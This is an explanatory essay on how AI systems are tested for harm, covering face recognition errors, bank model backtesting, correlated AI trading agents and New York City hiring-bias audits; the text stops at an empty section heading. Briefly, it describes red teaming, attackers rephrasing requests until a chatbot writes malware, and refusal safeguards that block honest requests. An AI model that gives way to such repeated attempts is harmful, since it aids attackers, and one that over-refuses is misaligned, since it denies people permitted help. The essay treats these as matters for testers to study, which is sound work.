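# Safety testing of AI systems, from business losses to misidentified military targets

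## What AI safety tests are and which harms they look for

An AI safety test is a planned procedure for finding out whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, or how often and how badly. The systems tested have little in common. Banks run models that buy and sell securities, employers use software to sort job applications, the public asks chatbots questions, and armed forces use software that proposes targets. All of these can do damage, but a test that catches a losing trading strategy does not show whether a chatbot would help a criminal write malicious code.

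Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI-related incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the count for 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI mishaps, so they partly reflect how much journalists write about AI.

### Harm, hazard and risk

The usual terms in safety testing come from engineering. *Safety aspects* (2014), an international ISO/IEC guide for people who write technical standards, defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. If a car's automatic braking relies on a camera that is blinded by low sun, the blinded camera is the hazard and a pedestrian's broken leg is the harm. The risk depends on how severe such injuries tend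 to be and how probable they are. Their probability depends on how often the car drives into low sun, how often someone is then in the road, and whether the driver can still brake in time.

The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and defines tolerable risk based on the current values of society. So a test can estimate a risk, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept it.

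These definitions suit machines that injure people, but they do not mention lost money or unfair treatment, the main complaints against trading models and hiring tools. Writers on AI therefore tend to use "harm" more broadly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), for example, also includes damage to legal and human rights, infrastructure and the public interest.

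US agencies use the term TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation, to cover all the ways of checking a system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, distinguishes the four in its outline for a future standard, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025). Evaluation, the broadest, means determining how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks it against the needs of its intended use. Suppose an employer orders software that ranks applicants by their resemblance to past hires. If it does exactly that, it passes verification. If the past hires were nearly all men and the employer wanted the best candidates, it may well fail validation. NIST uses "testing" more narrowly than people use "safety test" in ordinary speech,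 to mean measuring a defined characteristic by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure.

### When the model passes and the system fails

A model is the trained program, while a system also includes the data, the interface, the people who operate it and the setting where they use it. Face recognition shows why the difference matters, because its models do well in the laboratory, but those results don't establish how well the whole system works in use.

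Face recognition software turns each photo of a face into a set of numbers, compares two sets and gives the pair a similarity score. It declares a match if the score is above a chosen cutoff. A false positive flags something that is not there, in this case a match between photos of two different people. A false negative misses something that is there, in this case a match between two photos of the same person. Raising the cutoff reduces false positives but adds false negatives, so neither rate means much without the other. The American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's software at its default cutoff of 80%, and it falsely matched 28 members of Congress with people in mugshots. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for police work.

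The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes that episode and summarises NIST's laboratory results. At a cutoff that lets through one false match in a million, the best model in March 2026 missed about one true match in 500 when comparing mugshots. The miss rate rises to about one in 30 with visa photos and kiosk camera pictures, and surveillance footage is harder still. False positive rates also differ between groups. Among the ten best models, false positives were about 23 times as common for West African faces as for Eastern European ones, although the chief scientist of one face recognition company puts the gap between racial groups in practice at about 1.5 times.

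Now consider what happened to Christopher Gatlin, whom US police arrested for a brutal assault that he had not committed. Investigators had searched with a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face, and the software proposed Gatlin. Police then steered the victim towards identifying him and made the arrest without corroborating evidence. Gatlin spent 17 months behind bars. NIST's test uses much better photos and has no detective in it, so a model could pass with an excellent score and still play its part in an arrest like this one. (Whether the software in Gatlin's case would have scored that well is another matter. Companies choose whether to submit their models to NIST, and not all do.)

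Written rules do not necessarily prevent wrongful arrests based on face recognition. According to the complaint in a Kentucky lawsuit, a police department there allowed face recognition only as a source of leads, but a detective relied on a match alone and arrested the wrong man. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed and ruled that an uncorroborated AI conclusion cannot justify an arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). In Fargo, North Dakota, police first defended their safeguards in the case of Angela Lipps, who had spent more than five months in custody. About a week later the police chief apologised for mistakes in the investigation, MPR News (2026) reported. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reported over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology.

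Results from the street can mislead too. In *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) compare benchmark accuracies of up to 99.95% with trials by London's Metropolitan Police, in which independent reviewers could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. They are right that benchmark photos are too clean, but the two figures measure different things. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 passers-by, of whom 10 are on a watch list. The software spots all 10 and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, which adds about 100 false alerts. It is right about 99.9% of the people, but only about one alert in 11 is correct. This is because of the low base rate, the share of all cases in which the thing looked for is present. A low share of correct alerts therefore doesn't by itself show that a model did worse on the street than in the laboratory,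 though it does indicate how much a police officer should trust an alert.

### Five kinds of harm

Harms differ in how soon they are discovered, how obvious the victim is, and who tests for them. A wrongful arrest, for example, is discovered fairly soon and has an obvious victim. The entries below are typical cases, and there are many exceptions.

| Harm | Who is hurt | Is the damage reversible? | How soon is it seen? | Who usually tests for it? |
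|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial loss | The firm using the model, its clients, sometimes other firms in the market | Often, since someone can repay money; a bankruptcy is harder to undo | Minutes for a trading error, years for bad loans | The firm's own validation staff, with financial supervisors looking on |
| Unfair hiring and job loss | Applicants from the disfavoured group; workers whose tasks the software takes over | Partly; compensation does not restore lost years of a career | Months or years; a rejected applicant cannot see how others fared | Auditors working for the employer or vendor; economists study job loss afterwards |
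| Physical injury | Drivers, patients, bystanders | Minor injuries heal; deaths and many serious injuries are permanent | At once in a crash, sometimes years later in health care | Manufacturers; safety regulators, often after accidents |
| Help to attackers | The attackers' victims, who may never have used the system | Seldom; nobody can recall stolen data or a released virus | At the time of the attack or later; the AI's part may stay unknown | AI developers and government institutes |
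| Misidentified military targets | Civilians, or the attacker's own troops | Not for the dead | Within minutes, or never if nobody investigates | Armed forces and their suppliers |

Whether a harm can be reversed matters to victims, and official severity scales take it into account, as in the risk lexicon of the British product regulator OPSS. It also affects how the harm can be tested. A bank can try a new trading model with a small sum and switch it off if it loses money. Releasing a chatbot to find out whether it helps people make a biological weapon would be irresponsible, so that evidence has to come before release.

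Learning from experience also fails when the damage stays hidden. The US state of Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care for people with disabilities. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and gave wrong results for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Recipients complained, but neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

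A bank has a financial reason to test its trading model, but an employer who audits a hiring tool may find evidence that applicants could use in court. Governments have begun to run some of the tests for whether AI models could help attackers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models before and after release, as Rough (2026) explains in *AI safety*, a briefing for Parliament.

### How researchers sort recorded harms

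The five rows are one way to divide the subject. A more systematic way is to build a taxonomy, a set of categories with rules for assigning cases to them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built its taxonomy from recorded incidents.

CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* first divides harm into tangible harm, which an observer can verify, and intangible harm, which has no material effect or cannot be observed directly. Its categories include physical injury, financial loss, differential treatment and violations of privacy. Annotators then reviewed more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database using a fixed set of questions, such as how autonomously the system acted and whether physical objects were involved. They counted a case as AI harm only if they could link the AI's behaviour directly to the damage.

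While tracing these links, CSET's researchers noticed recurring patterns, which Hoffmann (2025) reduces to six in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. The original cases were not randomly selected, and the database had since grown by more than half, so Hoffmann checked the six patterns against a new random sample of 200 incidents.

In three of the mechanisms, somebody means to do harm. Developers may design a system to cause harm, such as an app that makes fake nude pictures of real people (harm by design). Users may misuse an ordinary system, for instance by having a chatbot write phishing emails. Outsiders may attack the AI system itself, perhaps to extract private data.

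The remaining mechanisms are unintentional. In an AI failure, the system makes an error, malfunctions or gives biased results, as in Arkansas. In a failure of human oversight, the people who should catch the error let it through. For example, one testing company used voice recognition to detect people taking English tests in place of UK visa applicants. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Staff reviewed the flags and still declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the British government cancelled thousands of visas. Hoffmann thinks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, probably played a part.

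The sixth mechanism is integration harm, in which a system works as designed but does damage because of where it is used. Chicago's police installed microphones that detect gunfire. The alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day, twice as often as before, so they took longer to reach people who had called 911. Counting the software's errors would not have revealed this delay. Job loss is often similar, because software that does the work better may eliminate more jobs.

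AI failure was the most common mechanism, involved in 89 of the 200 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had built the system to do harm or had misused an ordinary one. One incident can involve several mechanisms, so the counts do not add up to 200.

The 89 is not a failure rate, because nobody knows how many uses of AI went well in the same period. The database also draws on journalism, which favours striking stories, and it leaves out slow harms that never produce a distinct event, such as students learning less because they lean on AI. Hoffmann says that most incidents were unintentional, but she counted incidents as unintentional when the evidence on intent was unclear, which raises that share. The study is much better evidence that all six mechanisms occur than of how common each one is.

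Other taxonomies provide little independent check. For instance, the ten types of harm in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* are based on CSET's work.

### Why intent changes the test

AI safety covers both intended harm and accidents, which are different problems for a tester. The British government's definition includes both, according to Rough, and the *International AI safety report 2026* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) lists malicious use alongside malfunction.

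Testers can measure how often a system fails by accident by counting its failures in a sample of the situations it will meet. If the sample is fair, the failure rate carries over to real use. An attacker, however, searches for the situations in which the system fails. Someone who wants a chatbot to write malware will try one phrasing after another until something works, so a model that refuses 999 requests in 1,000 may offer very little protection. Making the model refuse more often can also block legitimate requests. Hoffmann points out that a safeguard that blocks phishing emails is likely to block some honest emails too, because the model cannot detect what the user intends.

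Military targeting systems are meant to cause harm, but they can also harm the wrong people by accident. A test therefore has to distinguish strikes that commanders wanted and could lawfully order from all other strikes.

### The families of test

Some tests use historical data. A backtest compares a model's predictions for past periods with what happened, and is the natural choice for trading and lending. An audit of outcomes examines decisions that a system has already influenced and compares the results across groups of people. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled high risk, and half as likely to be wrongly labelled low risk.

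Other tests take place before release, or at least away from real use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which makes it easy to compare models, but a model may have seen the answers in training. *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (ANSI, 2026) describes a programme launched in July 2026 that keeps its test data hidden from developers for this reason. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave. A success shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. An uplift study gives a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, to some people with the AI system and others without it, and measures how much better the first group does. A simulation puts the system in an artificial world, where a crash does no real damage, but the results depend on how closely that world matches the real one.

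A field trial uses the system in real conditions on a limited scale, as London's police did. After release, monitoring tracks the system's performance through error logs, complaints and incident reports. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid neglected such monitoring when it used face recognition to look for shoplifters. US regulators found that the company had not tested the software's accuracy before or after installing it, and had no procedure for tracking false alerts. Staff confronted customers because of false matches, and searched an 11-year-old girl.

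None of these families covers all five rows of the table. *Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation*, from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), noted that societies had yet to develop standardised procedures for safety testing. It called for testers to establish a baseline before deployment and measure any increase in harm afterwards. That would work reasonably well for hiring, but much less well for a biological attack, where the second measurement would come too late. NIST's 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, has each organisation assemble its own assessment.

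A single method that served every row would have to provide evidence before first use where the damage is permanent, and keep collecting it for years where the damage is slow to appear. It would have to account for attackers who search for weak points, ordinary users who stumble on them, and the recruiter, driver or officer who acts on the output. Its results would also need a common scale, so that someone could compare a small chance of a civilian's death with a large chance of an unfair rejection.

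## Testing for financial loss

Financial loss is among the easiest harms to test for because it has a common unit, trading results arrive every day, and supervisors have agreed on how many days a bank's losses may exceed its model's estimate before the bank must hold more capital to absorb losses. The tests work less well in a crisis, when many firms make the same mistake, or when a model's own trades move the market. They are least developed for AI agents, which take actions such as placing orders or paying refunds.

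### How a bank validates a model

Suppose a bank wants to use a model that estimates how likely each loan applicant is to default. Staff who did not build the model start by reviewing its design. They might notice that the developers trained it only on people who had received loans, so the training data include no evidence about the kind of applicant the bank used to reject. Next they backtest it on loans the developers had kept out of the training data. If the model gave 1,000 of those borrowers a 3% chance each of default, about 30 of them should have defaulted. The staff also run a rival model on the same loans. If a simple formula with five inputs predicts defaults as well as a neural network with 500, the bank gains little from the network, which has more ways to fail.

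The bank then limits how its employees may use the model. A model of consumer loans may be useless for loans to restaurants, for example, and the bank may want a person to decide on very large loans. Once the model is in use, staff keep comparing its predictions with actual defaults. If unemployment doubles, a model fitted to good years will probably predict too few defaults.

The main US bank supervisors describe these steps in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It replaced guidance from 2011 and is aimed mostly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. The supervisors also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. The guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management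 of models breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. A neural network that scores loan applications is therefore covered, but a language model that reads the application and writes a recommendation is not. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The OCC calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

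Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has no such exclusion. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), in force since May 2024, covers all models that inform business decisions, "regardless of technology". It applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. A generative model that informs decisions at one of these banks would seem to be covered, but the principles are very general. In October 2025 the PRA (2025) met 21 firms to discuss how to apply them to AI and machine learning.

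### The Basel backtest

Loan defaults can take years to appear, but trading gains and losses are known every evening, which allows a much sharper test. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of national supervisors, set out a common version of this test.

Each day, the bank's model estimates its value at risk (VaR), a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. If the VaR for Tuesday is $10 million and the bank loses $12 million, Tuesday is an exception. The bank counts its exceptions over the last 250 trading days, about a year. A correct model will produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average.

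The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets the current rule. A model with 0 to 4 exceptions is in the green zone, and the bank faces no penalty. A model with 5 to 9 is in the amber zone (yellow in the 1996 version), and the supervisor raises the bank's capital requirement. A model with 10 or more is in the red zone, and the supervisor either applies the highest capital multiplier or forbids the model. The multiplier is 1.5 in the green zone and 2.0 in the red.

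The boundaries come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of exceptions if the days are independent. The chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, where p is the true chance of an exception on any one day and C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a correct model, p is 0.01, so the chance of no exceptions is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%, and the chance of four or fewer is 89.2%.

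The table shows how often a correct model and three faulty ones would fall in each zone, based on probabilities from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. "Coverage" is the share of days on which the loss actually stays within the model's limit.

| True coverage | Average number of exceptions | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
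| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

About 11% of correct models, which have 99% coverage, will have five or more exceptions in a year by chance, while about 13% of models with only 97% coverage will be rated green. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a model with 97% coverage sets its loss limit about a fifth too low.

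If supervisors set a stricter threshold and failed every model with three or more exceptions, they would wrongly pass only 12% of the models with 98% coverage, but they would also fail 46% of the correct ones. The Committee therefore has an amber zone, in which a bank can present further evidence that its model is sound.

The bank has to count exceptions twice, once using its actual trading results and once using hypothetical results. The hypothetical results are what the previous evening's positions would have gained or lost if nobody had traded since. Without the hypothetical count, a trader's $5 million profit during the day could hide a bad forecast. The test uses the higher count. A day with missing data also counts as an exception, so a bank cannot improve its score by losing records.

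Few other tests of AI systems have known error rates, an agreed threshold and a set penalty for failing. But this test checks only whether a bank knows how much it could lose, so a model can stay in the green zone for years while the bank loses a little money every day.

### When the past is a poor guide

In March 2020, as covid-19 spread, many banks' models failed at the same time. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, counted 57 exceptions at nine systemically important US banks in the first quarter. Each bank averaged 6.3 exceptions in about 62 trading days, compared with the 0.6 expected from a correct model. The hypothetical losses on those days totaled $6.27 billion, but the banks more than made up for their losses on existing positions by trading during the day.

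Under the normal rule, the exceptions would have raised banks' capital requirements by $3.3 billion. US regulators suspected that the market rather than the models had caused them, and excluded all exceptions from 6 to 27 March. The PRA's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) explains that Britain's regulator also granted relief because automatic increases in capital requirements could have made the downturn worse.

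Abboud and colleagues ran several standard alternatives to the banks' models on simple portfolios of shares and bonds. The best of them had six exceptions on a mixed portfolio, which was about ten times as many as it should have had, but about as many as the banks averaged on much more complicated portfolios. This is decent evidence that the banks had not been unusually careless, though banks often set their limits cautiously, which may have made their models look better than they were.

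The calculation behind the zones assumes that an exception on one day doesn't make one more likely the next day. This is false in a crash, when ten exceptions may all have the same cause. The Basel Committee foresaw this problem in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), and noted that no VaR model is immune to it, because they all estimate future risk from past market data.

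The test also counts every exception equally, whether the loss exceeds the limit by a dollar or a billion dollars. On some days in early 2020, leading dealers lost more than four times their VaR, according to *Systemic US banks incurred 42 VAR breaches in Q1*, which covers a slightly different group of banks.

Very rare losses may not show up in the test. A loss that occurs on one trading day in 5,000, or about once in 20 years, has only a 5% chance of appearing in a 250-day backtest. To allow for this, the US rule in force in 2020 required banks to add a second estimate based on the most stressful period in their data, which was nearly always the 2008 financial crisis. But Abboud and colleagues found that the largest one-day market moves in the 2020 crisis were almost always larger than those in the 2008 crisis.

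Companies outside banking can suffer similar losses, but they have no agreed test to warn them. Zillow, a US property website, bought homes to resell and relied on its own forecasts of their prices. In the third quarter of 2021 it wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it expected to sell them for, and it decided to close its home-buying business. A trading desk learns the next evening whether its estimate was wrong, but a company that buys houses may buy thousands more in the months before it finds out.

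### When many firms use similar models

A backtest runs one firm's model on its own against historical prices. Suppose 20 funds have models that all react to the same signal by selling the same shares. Each fund will have tested its model on a history in which the other 19 were not selling, so all 20 models could pass their backtests and then fail at the same time.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that shared weaknesses in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. Buying from different suppliers may not help much. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a group that advises it on AI pointed out that failures can be correlated even when the underlying models differ.

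Language models seem to make similar mistakes. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. The usual formula for averaging correlated estimates gives this result if the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of about 0.7.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a test of how such correlation affects a market. The researchers built a simulated market with conventional trading programs, replaced some of these with language models of varying ability, and measured how the market changed, focusing on trades that fail to move the price towards the asset's true value. These mistakes mostly cancel out if traders make them independently, but if traders make the same ones, the price stays wrong, and adding more traders does not help. The language models'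 mistakes were correlated, more strongly so among the more capable models. A bank that upgrades to a better model might therefore reduce its own errors while making the whole market less stable.

Other evidence suggests that language models are less prone than people to herding, the tendency to copy others against one's own information. Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic herding experiment with language models in place of financial professionals. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). Chains of copying affected at most 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

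I do not think these results contradict each other, because two traders can make the same mistake without either copying the other.

Models with similar training may read the same misleading news in the same way, and an experiment on copying would not detect this. Neither result comes from a real market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found no study that measured herding among agents in live trading.

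Supervisors have begun to run their own tests. The Bank of England is simulating how AI agents might affect trading, focusing on herding that could deepen a sell-off, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Bank told Parliament in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that firms were not yet using advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole financial system, but that the risks could grow quickly.

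### When the market reacts to the model

Even a single model's trades can change the market enough to make its backtest inaccurate. Suppose a fund's records show that a share traded at $50 last March, and its backtest assumes that the fund could have sold a million shares at that price. An order of that size might have pushed the price down to $47, so the fund would have received up to $3 million less than in the backtest. Other traders may also notice the fund's pattern and trade against it.

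A simulated market can include such reactions. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models of different sizes and from different companies trade in one. Only a minority of the models tended to produce price bubbles by themselves, but bubbles sometimes formed in mixed groups too, and even the most advanced models did not reliably steady the market. They adapted their forecasts to what the other traders were doing, which could earn them higher profits at the expense of simpler models but could also make prices more volatile. A firm that tested such a model only for profit could approve it without detecting the added volatility.

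These simulations show that instability can arise, but not how likely it is in a real market, which also has human traders, trading halts and limits on borrowing.

### Agents that run business tasks

An agent that handles refunds is harder to backtest than a trading model. A tester can replay last year's customer requests and compare the agent's decisions with those of human staff, but those requests don't show how customers will react to the agent. Once a few customers discover a phrase that reliably produces a refund, others will copy it.

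Simulations can also test for financial loss. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of the AI testing company Andon Labs, gave language models a simulated vending machine business with $500 in starting money. Each model ran the business five times, and had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. The best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, counting cash and unsold stock. In its worst run, it sold nothing and finished with $476, because it acted as if its orders had arrived before they had and never recovered from the mistake. Today's models are far more capable, so the dollar figures are out of date. But the worst run is still worth reporting alongside the average, because a company that gives an agent control of its purchasing could lose money in a single bad run even if the average run is profitable.

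How much an agent can lose depends heavily on what it has permission to do. The OCC (2026) notes that a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Software without any AI had already caused large losses at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, in August 2012. Its technicians installed new order software on only seven of eight servers, and obsolete code on the eighth began sending millions of unwanted orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found. Backtesting Knight's trading strategies would not have revealed the error, because the fault lay in the installation.

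The OCC's suggestions for agents go beyond testing predictions. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a bank could list which actions an agent can take and which data and systems it can reach. A person could approve important actions beforehand, or watch the agent and be able to stop it. The bank could also track average performance and rare events that could do serious damage.

Simple limits can cap some of the losses an agent could cause. If an agent can issue at most 500 refunds a day, each for up to $200, it cannot lose more than $100,000 a day through refunds. The damage from an agent that can change a company's systems is much harder to cap, because a deleted customer database or a wrong price list could cost almost any amount.

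### What insurers cover

Ordinary insurance policies can leave companies exposed to the risk that remains after testing. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found significant gaps in standard cover for AI. The report also found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though there were few in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

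Some insurers are explicitly excluding the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. These policies cover other people's claims for injury or damage, so they would not have covered a firm's own trading losses even without the clauses.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and examines a model before agreeing to cover it. The buyer and the insurer must agree on a measure of performance, which is fairly easy for a model that predicts loan defaults. For an agent that answers customers, orders stock and edits the company's records, they would first have to agree on what counts as a failure.

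## Testing for harm to job applicants and workers

Hiring tools are harder to check than trading models because an employer rarely finds out how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Testers instead compare how often the tool selects people from different groups, or change the name on a résumé and check whether the score changes.

Measuring job loss requires separate methods, because software can treat every applicant fairly and still eliminate the jobs they are applying for. The number of jobs lost depends on how employers and customers respond to the software, so employment records provide the most direct evidence.

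### How a bias audit works

Suppose an employer uses software to decide which applicants get an interview. An auditor first records each applicant's group and whether the software selected them. For each group, the auditor then divides the number selected by the number who applied to get the selection rate. If the software selected 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women, the rates are 30% and 22.5%.

The auditor then calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its rate by the highest group's rate. For the women it is 22.5 / 30 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so this tool fails the test. But the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many US workplace civil rights laws, has called it "merely a rule of thumb" (quoted in Gerchick,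 Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

With only 200 applicants in each group, the gap might be luck. A standard check divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined, 26.25%. This gives a z of about 1.7, below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the software treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large would still occur about 9% of the time. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same rates, z rises to 3.8, and chance would very rarely produce such a gap.

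The impact ratio and the significance test can easily disagree, as these invented cases show.

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | z | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30% and 22.5% | 0.75 | Fails | 1.7 | No |
| 1,000 | 30% and 22.5% | 0.75 | Fails | 3.8 | Yes |
| 100,000 | 30% and 29% | 0.97 | Passes | 4.9 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 98% and 90% | 0.92 | Passes | 7.5 | Yes |

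The impact ratio doesn't account for the number of applicants, so a small employer can fail by chance. A very large employer can fail the significance test over a gap of one percentage point, because the test doesn't measure whether the gap is large enough to matter. The tool in the last row easily passes the four-fifths rule, but it rejects members of one group at five times the rate of the other (10% compared with 2%).

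Neither measure accounts for qualifications. If a job requires a licence that fewer women hold, a tool that checks only for the licence may have a low ratio. Equal selection rates can also hide bias if the women who applied were better qualified than the men. A low ratio is a good reason to investigate a tool, but it doesn't prove that the tool is unfair.

### New York City's experience

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144 requires employers that use a covered tool to have an independent auditor check it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish one as low as 0.4 and still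 comply, though the figure might prompt a discrimination lawsuit.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that decides its software only advises recruiters does not have to publish anything, and outsiders cannot easily check that decision.

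Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That figure makes the results look worse than they are, because one audit can report 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations), and some of those groups are very small, so a few low ratios will appear by chance. In the reports Wright and colleagues examined, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. If failures were independent, a 4% failure rate at about 30 ratios per report would still leave roughly 70% of reports with at least one low ratio.

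More seriously, an audit can follow all the rules and still reveal little about the employer that publishes it, because auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose one employer's version selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another's selects 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Each has an impact ratio of 0.6, but the pooled ratio is 1.0, which indicates equal selection rates.

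For tools that score applicants, the audit has to report how many people in each group scored above the median, but an employer may interview only the top few. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. If the employer interviews the top 100, of whom 80 are men, the audit would report a ratio of 1.0 between the women's and men's rates, but the ratio for interviews would be 0.25.

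Many applicants also decline to state their sex or race, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much that could matter. If x applicants are missing, the true selection rate of any one group must lie between two extremes:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

The lower limit is the ratio if all the missing people belonged to the group and the tool rejected them, and the upper limit is the ratio if it selected them. Say a tool selected 60 of 200 men and 54 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.9, and 50 more applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 54 / 250 = 21.6% and the ratio would fall to 0.72. Under this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. When they assumed instead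 that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

The law permits test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the reports used test data. In one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such an audit can't detect bias in the tool, because the tool didn't produce the scores. The rules also leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the software and how to interpret the evidence, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

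The city has done little to catch poor audits. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the New York State Comptroller's office checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of their complaints about hiring software never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Both reviews covered only companies that had published an audit, so neither could show how many other companies should have published one.

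The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. The city may be changing its approach. The department now has a new commissioner, more staff and a division for data analysis, and has made algorithmic decisions a priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

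### Changing the name on a résumé

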